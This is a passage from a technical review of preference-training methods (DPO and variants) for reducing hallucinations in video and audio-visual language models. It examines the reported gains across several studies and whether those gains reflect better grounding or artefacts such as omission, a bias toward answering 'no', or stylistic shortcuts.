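Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the probability change in DPO works as a reward. They had the fine-tuned model write up to 64 answers to each MSRVTT question in the new test and used the DPO model only to pick the best. Accuracy rose from 43.3 percent with a single random answer to 61.7 percent with 64, so the DPO model had evidently learned something about which answers were better. Accuracy was higher still, at 68.3 percent, when the DPO model wrote the answers itself.

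### How a caption error becomes a preference

For the published version of the paper, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025) had people check 75 of the GPT-4V captions. They found 21 incorrect facts in 14 captions, almost one in five of those checked, and 12 missing items in 8 captions. The sample is small, but every stage of the method depends on the captions, so even a modest error rate can be harmful.

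Suppose the woman in the kneading clip leaves the dough on the table, but GPT-4V, given ten frames, writes that she puts the bread in the oven at the end. The video model first learns to imitate this caption. ChatGPT then turns the caption into a question, "What does she do with the dough at the end?", with the oven as the reference answer. When the fine-tuned model gives its six answers, those that correctly say she leaves the dough on the table contradict both the caption and the reference answer, and probably score below 3. An answer that says she puts it in the oven becomes the chosen one, and DPO makes the hallucination more likely. If the clip then appears in a test built from the same captions, the hallucination counts as correct.

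The caption may also omit a true detail, such as the second woman and her jar, which the judge may then treat as invented, as in ARGUS. An answer that mentions her could then lose to one that mentions only what is in GPT-4V's caption, and the model would learn to leave such details out.

Another limitation is that the scores combine accuracy with relevance, clarity and completeness, so an answer can earn a 3 or a 4 despite a false detail. The loss treats that whole answer as good, including the false detail. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their automated test contains caption errors and recommend it only for developing models and choosing training settings.

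### Models that judge their own answers

Two related methods need no outside judge. *Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Videos using Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of them, VLM-RLAIF, two months before LLaVA-Hound-DPO was published. A fine-tuned video model writes two answers to a question, then chooses the better one using the video and its own captions of short segments. Ahn and colleagues collected 40,000 such preferences and used the older two-stage method of training a separate reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 67.2 to 76.4 percent on MSVD-QA and from 52.4 to 63.0 percent on MSRVTT-QA. On a five-point scale for correctness, the model scored 2.79 before this training, 3.26 after training without captions in the judging, and 3.63 with them. But the judge may rely on its captions too much.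 In the paper's example, the model compares two accounts of a weightlifter, and its stated reason for choosing one repeats its own caption almost word for word, so it would probably have been just as confident if the caption had been wrong.

*ISR-DPO* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2024), first released as i-SRT, repeatedly trains a model on its own judgments, starting from LLaVA-Hound's preference data. In each of nine rounds, the model answers the same 17,000 prompts twice, picks the better answers and trains on them with DPO. Ahn and colleagues report that, in the plain version of this method, the model favors answers that sound plausible over those that match the video, and its answers grow longer. To counter this, they have the model write a description of the video, improve it each round and consult it when judging. On 100 questions, the model's judgments matched people's 59 percent of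 the time without the descriptions and 75 percent with them.

Accuracy on MSVD-QA rose from 80.1 percent after the first round to 85.8 percent after the ninth. The descriptions explain only part of such gains. On the MSVD questions in LLaVA-Hound's new test, training with the descriptions raised accuracy from 74.3 to 80.4 percent. Training without them still raised it to 78.7 percent, even though the judge used was not much better than chance at matching human preferences. Either DPO can work well with very noisy labels, or some of the gain on these tests comes from something other than better grounding.

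### The model's own answers or someone else's

In LLaVA-Hound-DPO and both self-judging methods, the model in training writes both answers in a pair. Researchers call these answers on-policy, and they use off-policy for answers that the model would be very unlikely to write. Answers from people or a stronger model are usually more accurate, but the model in training may assign them too low a probability to learn from them as chosen answers. *LEANPO* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of answer in the LLaVA-Hound data and found that LLaVA-NeXT-Video gave the reference answers the lowest probability, below even hallucinated answers that the model had written in response to misleading text.

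Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, explain why this matters. Suppose the preferred answer comes from outside the model and the rejected answer is the model's own. The reference model gives them log-probabilities of −150 and −40. Training raises the preferred answer to −130 and leaves the rejected one unchanged. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.127, and the weight on the pair's gradient drops from 0.5 to 0.12. The pair now has little effect on training, but the model's own answer is still e⁹⁰ times as likely as the preferred one.

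DPO seems to learn slowly from answers far from the model's own. Yang and colleagues conclude that it can never learn such answers, but this is strictly true only if their probability is zero, and in a language model it never quite is. Training on an outside answer may also make similar statements in the model's own words more likely.

The rejected answer can also be one the model would be unlikely to write. Some developers take a correct description and insert an error, such as a dog running through the kitchen. If the model would never have mentioned a dog, training against that sentence doesn't correct its own mistake about the oven. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's most likely hallucination remains its most likely one after training on answers it didn't write. The proof covers only one training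 step and only correct words that don't appear in the training example, so it doesn't rule out that the word in the chosen answer could become more likely than the false one.

Both studies concern still images. The LLaVA-Hound paper includes one relevant experiment on video, in which the reference answers were always chosen and the model's own answers always rejected. Average accuracy on the new test fell from 66.1 to 62.8 percent, lower than before preference training. The drop fits the argument against outside answers, but this setup also penalized the model for its own correct answers.

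Pairs drawn from a model's own answers have a different weakness, because both answers may contain the same hallucination. If both wrongly put the bread in the oven and differ only in the color of the apron, the model learns only about the apron. If only the chosen answer mentions the oven, and it wins because the rejected one has worse errors, training reinforces the hallucination. If all six answers mention the oven and the judge correctly fails them all, LLaVA-Hound's rule drops the question. A model that makes an error 95 percent of the time will make it in all six answers about 74 percent of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). The errors a model makes most consistently therefore tend to be missing from the training data, and detectors that look for inconsistent answers tend to miss them too.

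Several methods try to make the chosen answers as accurate as outside answers and also likely under the model. Yang and colleagues have GPT-4V correct the false sentences in a model's answer with as few changes as possible. Before starting DPO, they fine-tune the model on the corrected answers to make them more likely. Rafailov and colleagues had already recommended a similar step for preference data from an unknown source, which was to fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers first. Yu and colleagues keep the model's own answers but train a classifier to decide whether each one contains any hallucination. An answer that fails this check can't be chosen, even if it is better than the alternative. Their method still can't use questions that the model always gets wrong.

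Wang and colleagues show a video model the reference answer as a hint and ask it to respond in its own words, then to revise its response. The result is likely under the model and close to the reference. The method can produce a good answer even to a question the model would otherwise always get wrong. But the hint passes on any error in the reference answer, and it may contain details the model can't make out in its sampled frames. Training on an answer that repeats those details could teach the model to state things it has no evidence for.

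## Does preference training reduce the errors, and does accuracy hold?

In six studies from 2025 and 2026, preference training raised the main score on a hallucination test by 0.3 to 36.5 percentage points. General accuracy stayed the same or improved in the four studies that measured it. But the largest gains came from old and weak models, and most of the scores come from questions with fixed answers.

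The gains below are in percentage points unless described as relative. A rise from 20 to 30 percent is a gain of 10 percentage points but a relative gain of 50 percent, and papers often use a percent sign for both.

### Rejecting the wrong clip as well as the wrong answer

LLaVA-Hound-DPO compares whole answers, so its training doesn't indicate which moment or object an answer depends on. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VistaDPO*, tried to supply that information. Their annotators produced about 7,200 questions from 3,878 videos, each with one chosen and two rejected answers. One rejected answer relates to the video but gets something wrong, such as the order of events, and the other is unrelated to the video. The annotators also marked the time span relevant to each question, a key frame, and the region of that frame that contains the relevant object.

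The training keeps the usual comparison between answers, with a weight of 0.7 on the related wrong answer and 0.3 on the unrelated one. It then adds comparisons in which the video changes. The model should find the chosen answer more probable when it receives:

- the right video instead of an unrelated one
- the time span that shows the event instead of another part of the same video
- the key frame instead of a copy with the important object masked

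A further term works word by word, to catch errors such as "before" for "after". The full loss is

L = L_answer + L_video + 0.4 L_span + 0.2 L_region + 0.1 L_word.

Huang, Chen and colleagues applied this to two models with seven billion parameters. On VideoHallucer, which requires the right answer to both questions in a pair, Video-LLaVA rose from 17.8 to 54.3 percent and PLLaVA from 38.1 to 57.8 percent. The paper reports these as relative gains of 205.1 and 51.7 percent. Accuracy on the basic questions, where the right answer is yes, also rose, from 95.1 to 98.2 percent for Video-LLaVA and from 75.1 to 82.5 percent for PLLaVA, so the models did not improve just by answering no more often.

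General accuracy also rose. Video-LLaVA's average on four short-answer tests went from 56.1 to 72.8 percent, and PLLaVA's went from 68.1 to 77.5 percent. On one of the four, TGIF-QA, Video-LLaVA gained 25.7 points. A model is unlikely to learn that much about video from 7,200 questions, so some of the gain probably comes from learning how questions on such tests are meant to be answered. The training data came from 14 existing video datasets, which may also have made the test material more familiar.

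Descriptions improved much less. On the part of EventHallusion where models describe rare events in their own words, the share of accepted descriptions rose from 7.6 to 12.1 percent for Video-LLaVA and from 6.1 to 12.7 percent for PLLaVA. The paper reports PLLaVA's gain as 108.2 percent, which is a relative increase of 6.6 percentage points over a low starting score. Cai and colleagues count 302 descriptions in this part of the test, so about 20 more of PLLaVA's descriptions passed and more than 260 still failed.

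In the most useful ablation (a run with part of the method removed), ordinary DPO on the same data raised Video-LLaVA to 38.1 percent on VideoHallucer, a gain of 20.3 points compared with 36.5 for the full method. Much of the benefit therefore came from carefully made answer pairs. Adding the comparison with an unrelated video to the comparison of answers raised the score by another 6.8 points. The time-span comparison, the part most specific to video, added only 1.3 to 2.8 points, depending on which other parts were switched on.

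### When the altered video still supports the answer

Ding and colleagues dropped the rejected answers and kept only the comparison between videos. Their method starts from an ordinary fine-tuning example, consisting of a clip v, a question x and a good answer y, and makes an altered clip v′. If Δ is the change in the answer's log-probability since training began, the loss is

L = −log σ( β [ Δ(y | x, v) − Δ(y | x, v′) ] ).

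The data takes little work to produce because nobody has to write or judge a second answer. But the method assumes that the alteration makes the answer wrong, and often it doesn't.

Playing the clip of the woman who washes her hands and then kneads dough backwards makes the original answer to "What does she do first?" false, so the reversed clip is a good negative example for that question. But the answer to "What color is her apron?" is still "blue." The loss still falls when the model gives "blue" a lower probability for the reversed clip, so the model is trained against a true answer. Ding and colleagues call this a false rejection.

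If the model represents the two clips in such a pair identically, the two terms in the formula cancel and the model learns nothing from it. If it represents them slightly differently, it can reduce the loss only by exaggerating a difference unrelated to the apron.

Drastic alterations avoid this problem but hardly reduce hallucination, because a clip from an entirely different video is so easy to tell apart that the loss drops quickly. Subtle alterations reduce hallucination more but also do more harm to general accuracy. Using another clip from the same long video improved hallucination scores by 3.5 points on average but lowered general accuracy by 1.1 points. Reversing the clip improved hallucination scores by only 1.0 point.

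To check that false rejections were responsible, Ding and colleagues trained one model on 3,000 questions about time, selected by GPT-4o, and another on 3,000 questions picked at random. They shuffled the frames the same way for both, which should usually make the answer wrong when the question is about time. The model trained on questions about time hallucinated less and kept its general accuracy. The other lost general accuracy, and its training was less stable. This is good evidence that an alteration has to suit the question.

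(Huang, Chen and colleagues report nearly the opposite about reversal, which they found to be the best of four ways to alter a whole video, at 67.2 percent against 54.3 for an unrelated video. But they used unrelated videos in their main experiment, and 67.2 percent is far above their best VideoHallucer result, so this figure is hard to interpret.)

The full method, PaMi-VDPO, avoids the need to sort questions in advance. It makes two altered clips for each question, one with shuffled frames and one taken from elsewhere in the same video (or cropped, if there is no other clip). It then measures how much each alteration changes the model's output, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence d, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities. Each clip gets the weight

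α_i = exp(d_i) / Σ_j exp(d_j).

An alteration that changes the model's answer is more likely to be a valid negative, so it gets more weight. The weighting is mild, however. With natural logarithms, the divergence between two sets of probabilities can't exceed log 2. If the method averages the divergence over the words of the answer, the larger of two clips' weights is at most two-thirds, so a false rejection still gets at least a third.

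The results fit this. The chosen weights raised scores by 5.3 points on the hallucination tests and 1.2 on general ones, while equal weights raised them by 4.6 and 0.4. Favoring the less different clip raised hallucination test scores by 3.8 points but lowered general ones by 0.7. The weights also depend on which changes the model already responds to. If it isn't sensitive to the order of frames, shuffling them won't change its output, and the method will give less weight to the shuffled negatives that could teach it about order.

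Ding and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision, another seven-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 examples. Its VideoHallucer score rose from 48.5 to 53.8 percent, and its average on three general tests rose from 67.0 to 68.2 percent. Training with a single unselected alteration per example still raised the VideoHallucer score to 51.1 percent, but it lowered the general average by 1.1 points, to 65.9 percent. This is the clearest case in these studies of a hallucination score improving while general accuracy got worse.

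The share of EventHallusion descriptions accepted rose from 33.2 to 38.5 percent, or about 16 more descriptions. Ordinary DPO on the same examples, with GPT-4o ranking the answers, lowered it to 31.7 percent. A second base model, LongVA, improved from 46.8 to 50.9 percent on VideoHallucer and from 58.7 to 60.8 percent on general tests. Its share of accepted EventHallusion descriptions rose from 22.2 to 34.8 percent, the largest gain on this part of the benchmark in either study.

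### Correcting the reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can also contain hallucinations. Gao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding*, trained a model to avoid these. They also built HAVEN, a test with 6,497 questions about short clips. In about 70 percent of the questions, the footage conflicts with what a model would expect from general knowledge. Another 20 percent test abilities such as counting, and the remaining 9 percent have no valid answer, so the model should decline to answer. The questions are yes-or-no, multiple-choice or short-answer, and GPT-4o-mini grades the replies.

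The training has two stages. In the first, the model imitates about 5,000 examples of long reasoning from QVQ, a model that reasons about still images. The researchers repeated each image to make a motionless video. In the second stage, the model answers questions about videos, and people delete or correct the false steps in its reasoning. This produces about 3,000 pairs, in which the corrected text is the chosen answer and the original is the rejected one.

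The two texts in a pair share most of their words, so the loss gives extra weight to the words that people corrected. It replaces the log-probability of an answer with

[ Σ_unchanged log p(y_i) + γ Σ_corrected log p(y_i) ] / ( n_unchanged + γ n_corrected ),

where each n is a number of tokens. If 5 tokens in 100 are corrections, they get 5 percent of the weight when γ is 1 and about 21 percent when γ is 5. The division stops long answers from scoring higher just because they are long.

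The base model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO-7B, had already been through one round of preference training. After both of the new training stages, its accuracy on HAVEN rose from 45.25 to 52.90 percent, a gain of 7.65 points (17 percent relative). But asking the base model to reason step by step gave 49.56 percent, so more than half of the gain needed no further training. The two stages together added the other 3.34 points. Gao and colleagues' main results include no score after the first stage alone, so they don't show how much the preference pairs added. They also include no test of general accuracy.

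The gain was uneven. Combining the published scores for each type of question gives the following averages. On questions with no valid answer, accuracy rose from about 16 to 43 percent. On conflicts with general knowledge, it rose from 51 to 58 percent, and on counting and similar abilities, it stayed at 39 percent. Nearly a third of the overall gain therefore came from the small group of questions where the right response is to decline. (These averages use the base model's scores from the paper's main comparison. The table of training results appears to repeat another model's scores in that row.)

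### Details from the wrong scene

*ELV-Halluc* tested whether DPO can stop a model from attributing details from one scene of a long video to another. The developers built training pairs from 148 videos held back from their test, using human-checked segment captions as the chosen answers. GPT-4o changed one detail in each caption to make the rejected answer. In 4,000 pairs, the new detail came from another segment of the same video, such as the name of a basketball player who appears later. In another 4,000, the detail appeared nowhere in the video.

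The test uses the same distinction. If a_in is the share of question pairs a model gets right when the false caption borrows a detail from elsewhere in the video, and a_out is the share when the detail is invented, then

ratio = (a_out − a_in) / (1 − a_in).

Before DPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got about 14.4 percent of the borrowed-detail pairs and 22.0 percent of the invented-detail pairs right in the main comparison, for a ratio of about 8.9 percent. A high ratio means borrowed details are especially likely to mislead the model. A low ratio isn't necessarily good, because a model that gets nearly every pair wrong also has a low ratio. SmolVLM, a small model with 1.0 percent accuracy, had a ratio of 0.5 percent.

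In the DPO experiment, training on borrowed details reduced the ratio from 8.3 percent in the base model to 6.0 percent. The 27.7 percent reduction reported in the abstract is relative; the absolute drop is 2.3 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 15.9 to 16.2 percent, or about ten more correct pairs out of 3,200. General accuracy on Video-MME, a broad test of video understanding, rose from 61.9 to 62.3 percent.

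Even the smaller ratio is partly misleading, because roughly a third of the narrowing between the model's scores on borrowed and invented details came from it getting worse at rejecting invented ones. The published accuracies and ratios imply that its score rose from about 12.3 to 13.6 percent on borrowed details and fell from about 19.5 to 18.8 percent on invented ones.

Training on invented details didn't reduce borrowed ones, and the ratio rose slightly to 8.6 percent. Training on all 8,000 pairs gave the best accuracy (16.4 percent) but a ratio of 8.4 percent, no better than before training. The developers say this combined model keeps most of the benefit of the borrowed-detail pairs, but these figures don't support that. Their conclusion also cites the 27.7 percent reduction alongside a 0.9-point gain on Video-MME, but the gain comes from a different model, the one trained on invented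 details.

The supplement to the version of *ELV-Halluc* for CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, compares several model families. It finds a correlation of only 0.10 between doing well on the ratio and scores on Video-MME, which tests general accuracy on video questions. A model can improve on ordinary video questions and still mix up scenes as often as before.

### Training models that also hear

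In *OmniDPO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built 9,141 preference pairs from 1,076 clips with soundtracks, for models that take both sound and video. One model described the sound. Qwen2.5-VL then wrote the chosen answer from that description and the video, and the rejected answer from the video alone.

They also compared the chosen answer's probability when the input was clean with its probability when noise was added to the picture or the sound. These noisy versions can be false rejections too. If the question is about the color of a car, the answer is still true when the soundtrack is noisy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that the model should merely be less sure when it has less information, but here the noise removes nothing the model needs to answer the question.

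On AVHBench, a set of yes-or-no questions that each depend on only the picture or only the sound, average accuracy on the two hallucination tasks rose from 70.9 to 81.0 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 73.7 to 76.8 percent for MiniCPM-o 2.6. Training on answer pairs alone left Qwen2.5-Omni at 70.2 percent, so most of its gain evidently came from the noisy inputs. They also reduced the model's share of yes answers from 64.4 to 44.3 percent on questions about the picture, where yes is correct half the time.

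For general ability, the paper reports average gains of 2.4 and 3.6 percent across an audio understanding test and an image reasoning test. It doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains, and neither test measures general video understanding.

Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026), in *Don't Let the Video Speak*, object that adding noise doesn't separate sound from sight, because a model can still guess the right sounds from a noisy video. Their method, audio-contrastive preference optimization (ACPO), replaces the soundtrack with one from a different clip. They took 5,000 clips with captions that mention both sight and sound, and had GPT-5 split each caption into a visual part and an audio part. From these they made two kinds of pair:

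- The model receives video A with soundtrack B and a request to describe what it hears. The chosen answer describes soundtrack B, and the rejected answer describes the picture in video A.
- The answer is the full caption of clip A. The model should find it more probable with the original soundtrack than with a substitute.

They mixed these with pairs like those used in OmniDPO. In their main base model, Video-LLaMA2 with seven billion parameters, they trained only the component that passes sound to the language model, and average accuracy on AVHBench's hallucination tasks rose from 75.6 to 78.8 percent. Training on the same pairs raised accuracy from 71.6 to 75.0 percent for video-SALMONN 2 and from 68.4 to 71.0 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni, but for these two they also adjusted the language model.

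Baid and colleagues also tested free-form descriptions by asking Video-LLaMA2 to describe only the sound in 400 clips and in 400 versions with a plausible but wrong soundtrack. One video showed frogs, but its soundtrack had a woman speaking and a cat meowing. Before training, the model reported a croaking frog; after training, it described the woman and the cat. CIDEr, which measures how closely a description's wording matches a reference caption, rose from 27.9 to 43.6 with the original soundtracks and from 13.1 to 30.6 with the swapped ones.

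With the original soundtracks, descriptions of the picture got slightly worse, falling from 22.7 to 20.4 on METEOR, the older wording measure. Baid and colleagues see this as a rebalancing of a model that had relied too heavily on the visuals. But in one of their examples the description lost real detail, with a package containing a sandwich becoming just crumpling plastic.

### The results together

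The table gives each study's main hallucination score before and after training. All before-and-after scores are percentages. The general score is the average of four tests for VistaDPO and three for PaMi-VDPO.

| Method and base model | Training data | Hallucination test | Before → after | Gain in points | Relative change | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VistaDPO, Video-LLaVA | 7,200 questions | VideoHallucer | 17.8 → 54.3 | +36.5 | +205% | 56.1 → 72.8 (+16.7 points) |
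| VistaDPO, PLLaVA | 7,200 questions | VideoHallucer | 38.1 → 57.8 | +19.7 | +52% | 68.1 → 77.5 (+9.4 points) |
| PaMi-VDPO, LLaVA-OneVision | 10,000 examples | VideoHallucer | 48.5 → 53.8 | +5.3 | +11% | 67.0 → 68.2 (+1.2 points) |
| PaMi-VDPO, LongVA | 10,000 examples | VideoHallucer | 46.8 → 50.9 | +4.1 | +9% | 58.7 → 60.8 (+2.1 points) |
| HAVEN's method, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO | 5,000 examples and 3,000 pairs | HAVEN | 45.25 → 52.90 | +7.65 | +17% | Not reported |
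| ELV-Halluc's borrowed-detail DPO, Qwen2.5-VL | 4,000 pairs | ELV-Halluc accuracy | 15.9 → 16.2 | +0.3 | +2% | 61.9 → 62.3 (+0.4 points) |
| The same model | 4,000 pairs | ELV-Halluc ratio (lower is better) | 8.3 → 6.0 | −2.3 | −28% | As above |
| OmniDPO, Qwen2.5-Omni | 9,141 pairs | AVHBench | 70.9 → 81.0 | +10.1 | +14% | No general video test |
| OmniDPO, MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 9,141 pairs | AVHBench | 73.7 → 76.8 | +3.0 | +4% | No general video test |
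| ACPO, Video-LLaMA2 | 5,000 clips | AVHBench | 75.6 → 78.8 | +3.2 | +4% | No general video test |

The rows suggest that weaker models have more to gain, though they can't be used to rank the methods because the tests and base models differ. The four models trained with VistaDPO and PaMi-VDPO started between 17.8 and 48.5 percent on VideoHallucer and finished between 50.9 and 57.8. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model, scores 49.6 to 52.0 percent on the same test without either method, so Video-LLaVA's 36.5-point gain may largely be catching up with newer models.

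### How much the evidence can bear

VistaDPO, PaMi-VDPO and ACPO, three of the six studies, score free-form text. HAVEN includes short answers, while ELV-Halluc and OmniDPO base their hallucination scores on yes-or-no questions. ELV-Halluc trains the model to prefer accurate captions but does not test whether the model's own captions become more accurate.

Even the free-form scores don't measure how many false claims a model makes. EventHallusion's judge checks whether a description agrees with one annotated event, and CIDEr gives higher scores to wording that resembles the reference. Huang and colleagues' survey lists captioning as a task in only three of 19 hallucination tests, and none of the six studies used any of those three. On one of these tests, ARGUS, the preference-trained version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video had a lower hallucination score than the version without that training, which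 is the most direct evidence available. That comparison covers one model from 2024, but the researchers who ran it had not designed the training.

The base models are also a poor guide to current systems. All six studies trained models from 2023 to early 2025, most with about seven billion parameters and none of them large. Stronger models make fewer and probably subtler errors, so a preference pair with an obvious mistake in the rejected answer might teach them little.

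Small gains may depend on test settings, such as the number of video frames the model receives. When Gong and colleagues gave Video-R1, another open model, 64 frames instead of 16, its accuracy on one set of questions from a hallucination test fell from 81.08 to 64.08 percent. A five-point gain from training at 32 frames could therefore be larger, smaller or absent at 128 frames.

Independent replications are rare, and the existing ones show smaller or less consistent gains. Baid and colleagues reimplemented OmniDPO on Video-LLaMA2, training only the audio component. Accuracy on AVHBench rose 3 points, from 75.6 to 78.6 percent, which supports the original finding but is well below the 10.1-point gain reported for Qwen2.5-Omni. On CMM, another audio-visual benchmark, the score went from 82.5 to 82.4 percent, whereas the original paper reported improvements for both of its models.

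Two groups have also rerun DPO with LLaVA-Hound's preference data. Huang, Chen and colleagues found that it raised Video-LLaVA's VideoHallucer score from 17.8 to 29.5 percent but lowered PLLaVA's from 38.1 to 36.2 percent. It also lowered both models' scores on EventHallusion's yes-or-no questions by more than 12 points. Ding and colleagues found that it raised LLaVA-OneVision's VideoHallucer score by 1.8 points and hardly changed its general accuracy. Both groups were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to optimize DPO. Still, the same preference data can evidently help one model and harm another. None of the six studies independently repeats VistaDPO, PaMi-VDPO, HAVEN's training or ELV-Halluc's DPO.

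The evidence is weakest on whether training against one kind of error reduces others. VistaDPO's results don't answer this, because its preference pairs cover objects, attributes, relations, on-screen text, actions and order, which are mostly the same categories VideoHallucer tests. More specialized training has mostly reduced only the errors it targeted. Training Qwen2.5-VL to reject invented details didn't stop it from confusing scenes, and HAVEN's training didn't improve counting.

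Training can reduce errors about one input while increasing errors about the other. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues used only the noisy-picture comparisons, Qwen2.5-Omni improved from 74.1 to 82.4 percent on questions about the picture but fell from 67.6 to 66.3 percent on questions about sound. In one category of CMM, its accuracy at rejecting things that weren't there fell from 90.5 to 66.0 percent. Conversely, when Baid and colleagues trained only on pairs that contrast two soundtracks, the model got worse at questions about the picture. Combining several kinds of pair avoided these losses in both studies, so a developer would need pairs for each kind of error that matters and a separate score for each one.

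## Is the gain better grounding, or shorter and more cautious answers?

A video model can score better on a hallucination test without perceiving video any better. It can describe less, answer "no" more often, or learn the style of preferred answers. DPO can also reach a low loss while making the preferred answers less likely than they were before training. There is a check for each of these problems, but much of the published evidence comes from still images, and the video results are mixed.

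### Saying less

ARGUS, the closest thing to an outside test on video, compared LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B with its DPO-trained version. The DPO version had a lower hallucination score (45 percent, against 59 percent for the original), but its omission score was 85 percent, compared with about 60 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Rawal and colleagues suggest that the trained model "plays it safe" by leaving out uncertain content.

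That may be right, but it depends on how much the model left out before training. Rawal and colleagues plot the original model's omission score on a chart, with marker size showing caption length, but give no figures for either. The original may have omitted nearly as much. In their *LEANPO* paper, Wang and colleagues list the original model's recall as 18.6 percent on DREAM-1K, a test of detailed video descriptions, so it already missed most of the content without any preference training.

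The 14-point improvement could also come partly from a change in what the model describes. ARGUS leaves most true actions out of its denominator, so a model can lower its score by replacing true actions with true static details. Suppose a ten-sentence description has three false sentences, five true actions in the right order and two true static details. Its score is 3/6, or 50 percent. If it instead has one true action and six true static details, its score is 3/9, or 33 percent, although three sentences are still false. Nobody has published the counts that would show whether this happened here. A comparison of two models from 2024 can show that a preference-trained model may hallucinate less and still omit a great deal, but it can't show that the training caused the omissions.

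*EVA-Cap* (2026), a captioning model for video with sound, provides clearer evidence of the trade-off, though it was trained with reinforcement learning rather than DPO. Rewarding complete captions raised their average length from 633 to 748 tokens, while hallucinations per 1,000 tokens barely changed, from 8.2 to 8.1. The average caption therefore went from roughly five hallucinations to six, so a simple count would make the model look worse. Adding a reward for precision reduced the total number of hallucinations, but only because the captions got shorter. They also missed more events, and the rate rose to 8.9 per 1,000 tokens.

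A long caption can still leave things out, so comparing captions of equal length doesn't rule out caution as the reason for a gain. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) found that preference-trained models that describe still images kept writing long captions but named fewer objects. To test whether length was responsible, the study made the trained models write more by adjusting the probability of the token that ends a caption. For three of them, this recovered only 2 to 9 percent of the lost object recall on one test and 8 to 24 percent on another. The extra text mentioned hardly any new kinds of object. A fourth model, HA-DPO, recovered more than half of a smaller loss, but on one test 60.6 percent of its captions ran to the length limit.

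Developers can build preference pairs that don't reward a model for leaving things out. *video-SALMONN 2* adds the number of events a caption misses to the number it gets wrong or invents, divides by the number of events in the reference, and marks the caption with the lower error rate as chosen. If the reference has ten events, a caption that misses two and invents two has an error rate of 40 percent, and is chosen over a shorter one that misses six and invents none. A rule that counted only hallucinations would choose the shorter one. If the rejected answers are usually longer, the model can also learn to prefer short answers. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025), a study of image captions, therefore balances the lengths of the two answers. That removes length as a signal, but as the longer captions above show, a model may still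 name fewer things.

### Answering no more often

Many hallucination questions ask about something that isn't in the video, so a model can score better on them just by saying no more often. This seems to have happened with DPO on LLaVA-Hound's preference data. Huang and colleagues report that this training improved results on hallucination questions but lowered accuracy on VideoHallucer's basic questions, where the right answer is yes. It also made the models' descriptions worse on a separate test.

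Paired questions expose this, provided that the study reports accuracy on both kinds. Suppose a model knows both answers in a share g of the pairs. In the rest it ignores the video and says yes with probability q. Its accuracy is

basic = g + (1 − g)q,

altered = g + (1 − g)(1 − q).

Adding the two and subtracting 1 leaves g, whatever the value of q. This sum therefore measures what the model knows separately from its tendency to say yes. In the table, g is always 20 percent:

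| Tendency to say yes (q) | Basic questions right | Altered questions right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 28% | 27.2% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 40.0% |
| 10% | 28% | 92% | 27.2% |

If a test had only altered questions, moving from the top row to the bottom would look like a gain of 64 points. The paired score corrects for that change but not for the move to the middle row, where it rises by almost 13 points even though the model's knowledge is unchanged.

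The published results for VistaDPO are sufficient for this check. Before training, Video-LLaVA answered 95.1 percent of basic questions and 20.3 percent of altered questions correctly, so g was 15.4 percent. After training, it answered 98.2 percent of basic questions correctly and got both questions right in 54.3 percent of pairs. Its accuracy on altered questions was therefore at least 54.3 percent, so g rose to at least 52.5 percent, an increase that a weaker tendency to say yes can't explain.

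The evidence for PLLaVA is weaker. The measure can never exceed the paired score, so it was at most 38.1 percent before training. After training, PLLaVA answered 82.5 percent of basic questions and 57.8 percent of pairs correctly, so the measure was at least 40.3 percent. We can therefore be sure of an improvement of only 2.2 points, although the paired score rose by 19.7.

### Learning the wording instead of the video

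A model could pass this check without using the footage, since GPT-4o got about a third of VideoHallucer's pairs right from the text alone. Training on questions written in a similar style might teach a model to recognize the altered questions.

Preference pairs can teach the same kind of shortcut if the chosen answers share a style. *mDPO* (2024) describes the result in Bunny, a model for still images. After standard DPO, Bunny often accepted a false description in the question or made an educated guess without relying on the image.

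The check is to measure the model's preference again with the visual input removed or swapped. Using the log-probability changes from the DPO loss, the strength of the preference given video v is

M(v) = β(Δ_w − Δ_l),

and the part that depends on the video is M(v) − M(v′), where v′ is a blank or unrelated clip. Suppose M is 0.5 with the right video. If it is still 0.5 with an unrelated clip, the model has learned to prefer the wording. If it drops to 0.1, most of the preference depends on the footage. An unrelated clip is probably the better choice, since a model may behave oddly when it gets a blank video. The pairs should also come from videos that the model didn't train on, and the chosen answer should be false of the substitute clip.

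In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) used almost the same measure on still images, but they removed a written caption. Each training example contained an image, a question, a helpful caption and two answers. They trained a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, with DPO and two variants, then measured how much the model's preference between the two answers weakened on 2,000 training examples when they removed the caption. For all three methods, the change was close to zero in most examples. Models that relied more on the caption also hallucinated less.

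This shows that the models made little use of the caption, but not that they ignored the image, which was always available. If the image already shows what the caption describes, a model that perceives the image well has little need for the caption. The correlation with hallucination suggests that the caption did help, but it doesn't show that relying on the caption reduces hallucination.

Ko and colleagues provide better evidence for that by changing the training. Their method, C²-DPO, adds a loss that falls as the preference with the caption grows stronger than the preference without it:

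L_c = −log σ( M(with caption) − M(without caption) ).

On its own, this loss could fall because the model stops preferring the right answer when the caption is missing, so Ko and colleagues also apply ordinary DPO to the examples without captions. On Object HalBench, a test of image descriptions, 1.6 percent of descriptions mentioned an object that was not in the image with the new method, compared with 2.5 percent with ordinary DPO on the same data. This difference is the 36 percent reduction reported in their abstract. Scores on three general tests hardly changed.

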